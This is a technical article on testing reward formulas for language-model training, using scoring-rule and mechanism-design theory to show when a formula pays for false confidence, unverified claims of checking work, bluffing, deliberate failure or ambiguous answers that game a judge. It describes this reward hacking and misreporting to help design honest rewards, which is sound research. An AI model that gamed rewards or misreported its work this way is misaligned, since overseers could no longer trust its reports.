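# Checking Reward Formulas for Incentives to Misreport Before Training a Model

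## How to tell what a reward formula pays a model to say

Developers first train a large language model, a program that produces text, to predict human writing. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more common. Developers often write by hand the rule that turns a model's output, and some check on that output, into a reward. This written rule is a *reward formula*. It may give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, add points when the model's stated confidence turns out to be accurate, or give points when the model says it has checked its work.

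Some reward formulas give a higher reward for a false report than for an honest one. A developer can often discover this on paper before training anything, because statisticians and economists studied the problem long before language models existed. Statisticians developed the theory of scoring rules to get honest probabilities from weather forecasters. Economists developed mechanism design, the study of rules for people who have private information and goals of their own. Together, the two fields supply four tests: which report gets the highest reward, whether the honest report always does, whether some behaviour is best in every circumstance, and whether doing the work gets a higher reward than only claiming to have done it.

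### Rewards, beliefs and reports

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training method of this kind. The model answers the same question several times, say eight, and the formula assigns each response a reward. Training subtracts the group's average from each reward, makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, and then moves to the next question. The model doesn't need access to the formula. As Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, repeated feedback is enough.

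The tests distinguish a model's belief from its report. The *belief*, p, is the chance that the model's answer is right, given what the model can work out. If the model answers a hundred questions with a belief of 0.7, about seventy of the answers are right. The word "belief" implies nothing about an inner life. The *report*, c, is the confidence the model states, so "I am 90% confident" means c = 0.9. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. The grader has only the report and whether the answer was right, so it cannot directly reward a report for matching the belief.

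Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a formula of this type with two functions, where f(c) is the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one.

### The best report

A model with belief p that reports c can expect, on average,

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

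The *best report* for a given belief is the c that makes this expression largest. Finding it is the whole of the test.

Suppose a developer's formula adds the model's stated confidence c to its reward when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong, so that f(c) = c and g(c) = −c. The expected reward is then pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c. For a model that is 70% sure, this is 0.4c, which is largest at c = 1, so the model maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty.

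So a model that is 70% sure does best to say 100%, which earns 0.40 on average, while an honest 70% earns 0.28. A model that is 30% sure does best to say 0%. The linear formula can therefore reveal only whether the model's belief is above or below 50%.

### Properness

A formula is *proper* if the honest report is a best report for every belief, and *strictly proper* if it is the only best report. The linear formula is not proper.

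The concern behind the definition comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters found it easier to study how a forecast would affect their score than to study the weather, and so took to "hedging" or "playing the system". To remedy this, Brier proposed scoring a probability by its squared distance from what happened. In one example with ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 (lower is better), while someone who forecast the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored 0.42.

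As a reward for a single stated confidence, the Brier score is f(c) = −(1 − c)² for a right answer and g(c) = −c² for a wrong one. The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines:

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p + 2pc − c²

= −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report, c, appears only in the first square. That square is zero when c = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one. The remaining term, −p(1 − p), is the honest model's expected reward.

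The logarithmic score is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), has slope p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive below c = p and negative above it, so this score is strictly proper too. Unlike the Brier score, it gives an infinite penalty to a model that says 100% and is wrong, so developers cap the penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the penalty to about 6.9.

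For a model that is 70% sure, the three formulas give these expected rewards:

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.28 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.30 | −∞ |

There are infinitely many proper scores, and a graph of expected reward shows why. For a fixed report c, the expected reward plotted against the belief p is a straight line from g(c) at p = 0 to f(c) at p = 1. The best report at a given belief is the one whose line is highest there. The upper edge of all the lines together is a convex curve, one that never bends downward. A formula is proper when the line for every report c touches that edge at p = c. With the linear formula, all the lines cross at p = 0.5, and only those for 0% and 100% reach the edge anywhere else. Any convex curve also gives a proper score if its tangent line at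 p = c sets the rewards for report c.

This is essentially the representation that Leonard Savage published in 1971. McCarthy had characterised proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied scores for confidence in test answers. Tan and colleagues consider that paper the closest forerunner of their own because it adds a reward for correctness. The standard treatment is now Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007. They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

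When a model reports a quantity instead of a probability, such as the grade it expects for its own work, the best report depends on how the formula measures error. Squared error rewards reporting the mean of the model's belief, while absolute error rewards reporting the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Suppose a model thinks its essay has a 60% chance of 10 points and a 40% chance of 0. Its best report is 6 under squared error but 10 under absolute error, where reporting 10 gives an expected miss of 4 points and reporting 6 gives 4.8. Under absolute error, raising the report pays off all the way up to 10 because each small increase has a 0.6 probability of bringing it closer to the true grade and a 0.4 probability of taking it the same distance further away.

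Suppose a formula penalizes the model by the distance between its confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's best report is then the median outcome, which is 1 whenever its belief that the answer is right exceeds one half. This formula therefore has the same best reports as the linear formula, and the two differ only by a constant added for a right answer that does not depend on c. It is easy to choose this formula by mistake because "one minus the distance" looks like a natural measure of accuracy.

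Extra terms can also spoil a proper score. Adding a term that does not depend on the report is harmless to honesty, but a bonus that rises with confidence encourages overstatement. Suppose a developer adds 0.2c to the Brier reward, perhaps because users like confident answers. The expected reward becomes −(c − p)² + 0.2c plus a constant, and its peak moves to c = p + 0.1. The model now does best by overstating every belief by ten percentage points, up to the limit of 100%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) derives a similar inflation when a proper score is combined with a second reward, and calls the result the Perturbation Lemma. The developer has to test the full sum used in training, because a proper component guarantees little about it.

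### Dominance and incentive compatibility

Some lies increase a model's reward however likely its answer is to be right. One behaviour *dominates* another if it earns at least as much in every circumstance and more in some. Suppose a formula gives 1 for a right answer and a further 0.2 if the response contains the words "I have verified this result", and nobody checks whether that is true. With the sentence, the model earns 1.2 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. Without it, the model earns 1 or 0. Including the sentence therefore dominates leaving it out, and we can show this without estimating any probability.

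Mechanism design bases its central definition, incentive compatibility, on the same comparison. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose papers of 1972 and 1973 introduced the term *incentive compatible* for schemes under which each participant does best by reporting truthfully. The strong version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires that no participant can gain from a false report, whatever the others report. The weaker, Bayesian version requires only that no participant can gain on average over what the others might know, assuming the others report truthfully. Schemes that reward several models for agreeing with one another usually satisfy at most the Bayesian version.

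*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) states the strong version for auctions. A bidder who values the good at v, receives an amount x and pays a price t is left with vx − t, and the auction passes if no bid ever leaves the bidder better off than a bid of v. The paper also uses a 1981 result by Roger Myerson that makes the test much shorter. An allocation rule can be made truthful by some set of prices exactly when a bidder who raises their bid never receives less.

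With one model and one grader there are no rival bidders, and the "circumstances" are things like whether the answer is right or whether the grader notices a false claim. Stating confidence honestly cannot be dominant, because it does not earn the most in every circumstance. If a model is 70% confident and its answer is right, stating 100% earns more under the Brier score than stating 70% (0 against −0.09). Honesty does earn the most on average under the Brier score, and scoring rules with this property are called proper.

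The revelation principle, also from mechanism design, offers a way to repair a formula. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies it to scoring rules. If every belief has some best report under a formula, then another formula exists that is proper and pays an honest report of each belief what the best report used to pay. The designer works out in advance which report each belief would lead to and builds that into the rule. For the linear formula, this means paying +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one at any stated confidence above one half, and 0 at any confidence below. Honesty is now a best report, but not the only one, since 60% and 95% earn the same. This shows that the linear formula could have extracted only whether the model's confidence was above one half.

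### Effort

A model can be honest about work it didn't do properly. The effort test compares the expected rewards for doing the work, not doing it, and only saying that it was done.

A reward formula for a coding task might give 1 point for a correct fix and 0.3 for stating that the tests ran, and subtract 0.1 for actually running them. If running the tests raises the chance of a correct fix from 50% to 65%, a model that runs them and says so has an expected reward of 0.85. The expected reward is 0.80 for a model that falsely claims to have run them and 0.50 for one that does neither, so the formula slightly favors doing the work. On a harder task, where the tests raise the chance only to 55%, running them and saying so yields 0.75, less than the 0.80 for the false claim. The result depends on how much the work improves the answer, so a developer has to make this comparison for easy, middling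 and nearly hopeless tasks, not just for an average one.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a simple case of this comparison. A model has to decide whether a short Python program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which earns a reward of r if a checker confirms the failure. Or it can answer "correct", which always earns b because no test can confirm that answer. When the program has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that still earns b, while an honest attempt to find a failing input earns r only with probability p, the model's success rate. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward when pr exceeds b. One of the paper's code models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so for that model r has to be more than about 1.36 times b.

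A reward formula also fails the test if it violates the *effort condition*, which requires that an honest model get a higher expected reward when its answer is more likely to be right. The Brier score alone violates this condition because an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is its belief that the answer is right. That is −0.21 at a belief of 0.7 but 0 at a belief of 0, so a model can get the higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on this reward alone, and its accuracy fell to practically zero on all four datasets. Adding a reward for correctness can fix this if it is large enough relative to the confidence score.

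Economists have studied a subtler version, in which forecasters must spend resources to gather information. Under the Brier score, a model with a belief of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25. If a long calculation would move its belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, its expected score would rise to −0.09, a gain of 0.16. If the calculation would only move the belief to 0.6 or 0.4, the gain would be 0.01, which even a small length penalty could outweigh.

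*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that not every proper score gives an agent reason to put effort into gathering information, and finds the quadratic and logarithmic scores optimal in different scenarios. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies a forecaster who either makes the effort or does not and who must report on several quantities at once. In that setting, a V-shaped rule is close to optimal. The best rule therefore depends on the setting, and a developer who wants a proper score still has to choose which one to use.

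### Running the tests

For a formula with one stated confidence, algebra is quickest. If honesty is the best report for every belief, the slope of the expected reward must be zero at c = p, which means that

c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 for every c,

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two payments. If f also rises everywhere, the condition is sufficient for strict properness: the slope of the expected reward then equals f′(c)(p − c)/(1 − c), positive below the belief and negative above it. Tan and colleagues prove an equivalent condition as part of their main theorem. For the Brier score the left side is 2c(1 − c) − 2c(1 − c), which vanishes. For the linear formula it is 2c − 1, which vanishes only at one half.

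When the formula has caps, steps or lookup tables, a grid is easier. You compute the expected reward for every pair of belief and report, with both running from 1% to 99% in one-point steps (9,801 pairs), and mark the report that earns the most for each belief. With a strictly proper formula, every mark falls on the diagonal, where the report equals the belief, while with the linear formula the marks collect at reports of 1% and 99%. You can use the same grid to check the effort condition, which requires the expected reward along the diagonal to increase with belief.

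The grid of beliefs needs to be finer near 0% and 100%. Tan and colleagues tested a formula that gives a reward of 1 + k ln c for a right answer and k ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, with k about 0.19. It violates the effort condition only for beliefs below 1/203, or roughly half a percent, so a grid in whole percentages would miss the violation.

Formulas with many parts call for an automated search for profitable lies, but checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A rubric with twenty yes-or-no claims already allows about a million combinations. Milionis and Pires prove that in an auction with n bidders who can each make one of two bids, finding a single hidden violation of truthfulness can take on the order of 2ⁿ queries. Distinguishing a truthful auction from one that is far from truthful takes far fewer queries, roughly in proportion to n. A search that finds no profitable lies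 is therefore decent evidence that they are not widespread, but poor evidence that none exist. A proof is stronger where one is feasible, and *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) describes a method in which a person constructs the proof of an incentive property and a computer checks it.

The published tools for checking language-model rewards work by search. The closest to the tests described here is *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which audits rewards for models that look things up and cite what they found. The audit edits a logged response so that it breaks a rule, then checks whether the edited version gets at least as much reward as the original. One edit deletes the searches and keeps the answer. Another changes a citation to a passage that is in the collection but that the model never retrieved.

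Under a reward that counted only right answers and penalized tool use, deleting the searches always raised the reward. With a formula of seven weighted terms, that edit no longer worked, but the false citation still raised the reward for up to 6.7% of the questions. A larger penalty for this specific violation reduced the figure to zero. Adding more penalties brought it back up to 3.4%, because swapping the citation sometimes removed a different penalty that the original response had incurred. This is a good reason to test the whole formula again after every repair.

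Other tools look for faults in the grader. Ray generated wrong answers and fed them to checkers with deliberately planted bugs, which accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers. A simple search over ready-made responses found a rewarded wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. An established open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's stricter standard. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures the share of programming tasks that reward an incorrect solution. Of 873 solution attempts from one model's training data, 19.4% passed their tests although the code behaved differently from the true fix on a case the task described. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a second model to find responses that a learned reward scores too highly.

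There appears to be no published tool that tests a written reward formula for properness, perhaps because a spreadsheet can do most of the testing.

### The optimum and the trained model

All of these tests find the optimum of a formula. Training takes a limited number of small steps from wherever the model starts and may never reach that optimum, so the tests may not predict what a trained model will report.

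It is worth something, because the expected reward also governs the direction of the steps. Take the linear formula and questions that the model gets right 70% of the time without being able to tell which ones. Suppose the responses in a GRPO group share an answer and have an average stated confidence of m. If the answer is right, a response with confidence c beats the group average by c − m, and if it is wrong, it falls short by the same amount. Over many questions the net push is 0.7(c − m) − 0.3(c − m) = 0.4(c − m). Training keeps favouring the most confident responses in the group, and nothing in the formula stops this before 100%. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which can change the result.)

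Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of calculation and found that comparing pr with b worked well as a warning of serious trouble. They measured p before training, then trained models with pr above and below b in seven conditions, using code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr above b ended in collapse, which they define as the model giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that called for it.

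The reward comparison missed other effects too. On one logic task with pr at 0.95 times b, all four runs first slid towards bluffing and then recovered, because the checker rewarded only valid attempts and the model got better at making them. Bottman and Oblomkov then replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward at the start was the same. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real checker did not. Rewarding honesty too much also caused harm. With pr at three times b, two code models learned to report bugs so often that they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. The comparison for buggy programs doesn't show this because it leaves out correct programs.

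Two formulas can also share an optimum and still train a model differently. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on five strictly proper scores, using the same 7,076 forecasting questions and the same number of steps. On new questions, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency ranged from 4.3 percentage points with the logarithmic score to 9.5 with a score that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The untrained model's gap was 11.0. Most of these conditions had only one training run, so the exact ranking may not hold up, but Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) also found differences between scores in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, the models learned fastest with the logarithmic score and slowest with the Brier score.

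Part of the explanation may be how sharply each score falls away from its peak. In an example by Shao and colleagues with a hundred possible outcomes, the spherical score (another strictly proper rule) gives 0.9011 for the ideal report and 0.9010 for one that ignores part of the target. A difference that small hardly affects training. Under the Brier score, a model that is 70% sure and says 80% loses just 0.01. It would help a developer who runs a grid to check how much the score drops near the peak, as well as where the peak is.

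A reward formula that fails on paper sometimes does no harm in training. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If the model believes it has probability p of being right and reports that honestly, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On hard questions it therefore does better to answer wrong on purpose and state zero confidence, which gives a reward of 0. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath, the 3-billion-parameter model did this on easy and hard questions alike, and its accuracy fell to about zero. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary training at every level of difficulty, even though the model got only about a third of the hardest questions right. Tan and colleagues leave open when the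 failure occurs. Chance may be part of the explanation, because a model has to produce the behaviour before training can reinforce it.

The same holds for penalties. Liu and colleagues' repaired formula was sound on the cases they had checked, but when they trained a model with it, the added penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 responses. In two of the seven groups where the penalty appeared, every response received it, so subtracting the group average cancelled it.

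A deeper version of the objection concerns what the model does after training. Mechanism design takes an agent's goals as fixed and arranges payments around them. But training shapes the goals themselves, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, and the developer wants honesty to carry over to situations where an honest answer earns no reward. A strictly proper formula determines which report earns the most reward on the questions the grader scores, but not what the model will tell a user when there is no grader.

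## Grading answers right or wrong, with and without credit for abstaining

The simplest reward formula gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model that assigns probability p to its answer being right has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Answering is never worse, because a wrong answer earns the same as abstaining. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. This matters most when a developer also uses such a benchmark for training.

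Subtracting a point for wrong answers doesn't remove the incentive to guess if abstentions lose the point too. A model that answers with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is above the −1 for abstaining whenever p > 0.

Under either version, GRPO can only make abstentions rarer. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, every response gets the same reward, so training reinforces none of them. In a group with a right answer, abstentions score below the group's average, so training makes them less likely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the 1-or-0 formula to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Before training, the model got 38.7% right and abstained on 6.0%. Afterwards, it got 56.3% right, answered the other 43.7% wrongly and never abstained.

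### The threshold for answering

Let the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer be r_c, r_a and r_w. Answering has the higher expected reward when p r_c + (1 − p) r_w exceeds r_a, that is, when

p > (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w).

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. With the 1-or-0 formula it is zero.

A developer can also choose the threshold first and derive the rewards from it. Tan and colleagues restate a scheme from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Putting these values into the expression gives a threshold of t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so at 75% confidence the expected reward for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%.

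The penalty isn't necessary, because only the differences between the three rewards matter. A formula that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has the same threshold. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, which makes the two formulas identical.

An abstention under this scheme is a coarse report: it tells the user that the model's belief is below t. Reporting that truthfully is a best report for every belief, so the formula is proper. It meets the effort condition only in part. If t is 75%, a model that works hard enough to raise its belief from 30% to 60% still earns 0. (Tan and colleagues get around this by averaging the scheme over many thresholds, which turns it into a reward for numerical confidence.)

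In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), prompts stated increasingly large penalties for errors, but models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty was far larger than the reward for a right answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so they were still tracking their uncertainty but not acting on it. Training a model to follow a threshold in the prompt is harder than training it for one fixed threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which addresses this problem, describes an earlier attempt that drew thresholds at random during training and failed to produce a consistent strategy.

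### A penalty as large as the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets a fixed threshold, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. For comparison, they trained the same models with +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. A larger language model graded each answer against a reference answer.

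They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 25% and 75%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, when the model could read retrieved web pages:

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
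| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as they should. The table also allows a rough check on which answers were replaced by abstentions. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, right answers fall by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the replaced answers would have been right. This is within the 50% to 75% range that the formula predicts. When the threshold rises from 25% to 50%, the figure is only 13%, well below the predicted minimum of 25%. These figures compare separately trained models, so the agreement in the first case may be partly luck.

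Wei and colleagues' main measure, truthfulness, is by default the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average three-way reward, so a model trained on that reward would be expected to score well. Their results on difficult questions, which almost no method could answer, are more informative. On these, the model trained on the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained without credit for abstaining gave a wrong answer to nearly every question.

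The threshold also depends on what fraction a of right answers the checker recognises. A model with belief p gets +1 with probability ap, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p exceeds 1/(2a). If the checker recognises 60% of right answers, the model has to be 83% sure. If it recognises fewer than half, abstaining is always better. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, got practically none right and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to a less fine-grained signal, but a rule that rejects right answers with unexpected wording would have the same effect.

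*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as an option. Right answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
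| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining can't beat it. The jump in Granite's abstentions also makes sense, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gives every answer the same probability of being right, equal to its average accuracy. It should answer every question until the threshold passes that accuracy, then abstain on all of them. Granite's accuracy before training was 46.8%, and its abstentions rose from 7% to 78% as the threshold moved from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and its abstentions rose more gradually. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are imprecise.

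On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. It had abstained on 0.03% of them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first teaching the model to say "I don't know" on some of the training examples, but this could make it abstain too often. After one version of this preparation, training with an abstention reward of 0 produced 96.1% abstentions and 1.9% right answers.

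### Why models stopped answering

Gao and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions with Wei and colleagues' rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

The average reward explains much of this. Before training, the model answered 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong, for an average reward of −0.17, while abstaining on everything gives 0. A model that answered only the questions it was more than half sure of would score higher still, but abstaining on everything is presumably much easier to learn than telling those questions from the rest.

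Gao and colleagues also examined the groups of eight responses that GRPO compares. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, most contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions score above average and training makes them more likely. Any abstention reward above the reward for a wrong answer has this effect. Once all eight responses are abstentions, their rewards are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model can fail to prevent it.

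To fix this, Gao and colleagues made each response's reward depend on the rest of its group of eight. If at least one of the eight responses is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first half of training, they used this reward for only half the questions and the 1-or-0 formula for the others.

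The new reward gives the maximum on every question to a model that always abstains, but GRPO doesn't reward this directly because it compares responses only within a group. The incentive therefore depends on whether one response does better by answering or abstaining, given the other seven in its group. If p is the chance that its answer is right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1. If z is the chance that none of the other seven is right, abstaining has an expected reward of 2z − 1. Answering is better when p exceeds z.

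This threshold depends on the model's behaviour. If all the other responses are attempts with the same chance p of being right, then z = (1 − p)⁷ and the threshold is about 20%. If the model attempts an answer only one time in ten, the threshold is about 63%, and it approaches 100% as attempts become rarer. The reward thus reinforces whichever habit the model already has, which makes the first stage of training important. Including that stage lowered the final model's abstention rate on NaturalQuestions from 50.0% to 40.6% and raised the share of questions it got right from 36.0% to 42.7%. When Gao and colleagues used only the 1-or-0 formula in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and the second stage couldn't restore them.

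The repaired training had a higher score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, than the three-way reward in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on NaturalQuestions, where the repaired training scored 2.1 points and the three-way reward scored 6.8.

Gao and colleagues also had to close a loophole in the grading. When the judge alone decided whether a response was right, wrong or an abstention, models learned to give ambiguous responses. The judge might count "possibly Canberra, but I can't be sure" as right if the answer is Canberra and as an abstention if it isn't. Such a response scores +1 or 0, so it never does worse than a plain answer or a plain abstention, and sometimes does better. To prevent this, they searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge saw it, and counted any match as an abstention.

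### A bonus that rises when the model fails

A reward for abstaining that rises as the model's success rate falls seems to invite failure on purpose. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use a bonus of this kind. They begin with the rewards +1, 0 and −1 and calculate each response's *advantage*, which is its reward after GRPO's normalization. They then take the group's success rate among attempts,

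p̂ = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers),

and add λ(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of every abstention, with λ set to 1. The bonus is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half of them did and −1 if all succeeded. A group with no attempts gets no adjustment.

Wrong answers raise the bonus for abstaining. In a group with four abstentions, two right answers and two wrong ones, each abstention has an advantage of 0 and a bonus of 0. If the two right answers had been wrong, each abstention would have an advantage of +1 from the ordinary comparison and another +1 from the bonus.

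But the wrong answers don't benefit. Each has an advantage of −1, and GRPO changes the probability of a response according to that response's own advantage, so training makes the failures rarer. No single response gains by failing on purpose, because the wrong answers that affect p̂ can't receive the bonus, which goes only to abstentions, and abstentions don't affect p̂. This protection depends on the training method. In the example, the failures raise the sum of the group's advantages from 0 to 4, so a method that reinforced whole groups by their totals would encourage them.

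Pan and colleagues criticise the three-way reward for fixing the threshold for answering at one half, however hard the questions are, but their bonus doesn't move that threshold. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the expected reward for answering exceeds the reward for abstaining by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If abstaining earns 1 − 2p instead of 0, the difference doubles to 2(2p − 1), which still changes sign at one half. Normalization changes the size of the difference but not where it is zero. The bonus can therefore make the model learn faster, but the rule it learns is still to answer when p is above one half.

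The measured benefit was small. Pan and colleagues compared the bonus with the plain three-way reward on 31 test sets, using a score that falls both when a model answers unanswerable questions and when it abstains needlessly. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the bonus on 17 of them, after a single training run of 20 steps. The results for different values of λ were erratic. On FreshQA, which tests for outdated knowledge, accuracy was 54% with no bonus, 37% at λ = 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small bonus destabilises training, but with one run for each value, the drop at 0.3 could just as well be chance.

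They had first tried adding the bonus to the reward before normalization. On hard questions, this raises the group average and so reduces the advantage of the rare right answers. Average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the three-way reward.

### Benchmark scores that reward guessing

The same threshold test works for the scores developers use to compare finished models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, ranks models by the share of questions they get right, and acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy for that score. It also reports accuracy on attempted questions only, which rewards abstaining too much. One more answer raises that figure only if its chance of being right exceeds the model's current success rate on attempted questions, so a model does best by answering only the question it is surest of.

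SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. For C right answers out of A attempts on N questions,

F = 2C / (N + A).

If a model answers one more question and believes it has probability p of being right, the numerator rises by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. The score goes up on average when p exceeds C/(N + A), which is F/2. For example, a model that attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right has an F-score of 0.375, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right will raise its score on average. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, warns that the score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. That understates the problem, because F is below 1 for any model without a perfect score, which puts the threshold below 50%. The threshold falls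 as the score falls, so weaker models have more reason to guess.

Gao and colleagues' reliability score equals (1 − U)(1 − W) + UR, where U, W and R are the shares of abstentions, wrong answers and right answers. Replacing an abstention with an answer raises this score when p, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds 1 − 2U. A model that abstains on more than half the questions can therefore improve its score with answers that are certainly wrong. After training with the three-way reward, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 83.0% of NaturalQuestions and scored 26.0. It would have scored 31.6 if it had given wrong answers to another 10% of the questions instead of abstaining.

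Other benchmarks subtract points for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The systems aren't told about the penalty, because the benchmark is meant to measure how they behave as sold.

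*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Partly right answers count the same as abstentions. The confidence threshold for answering is one half, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

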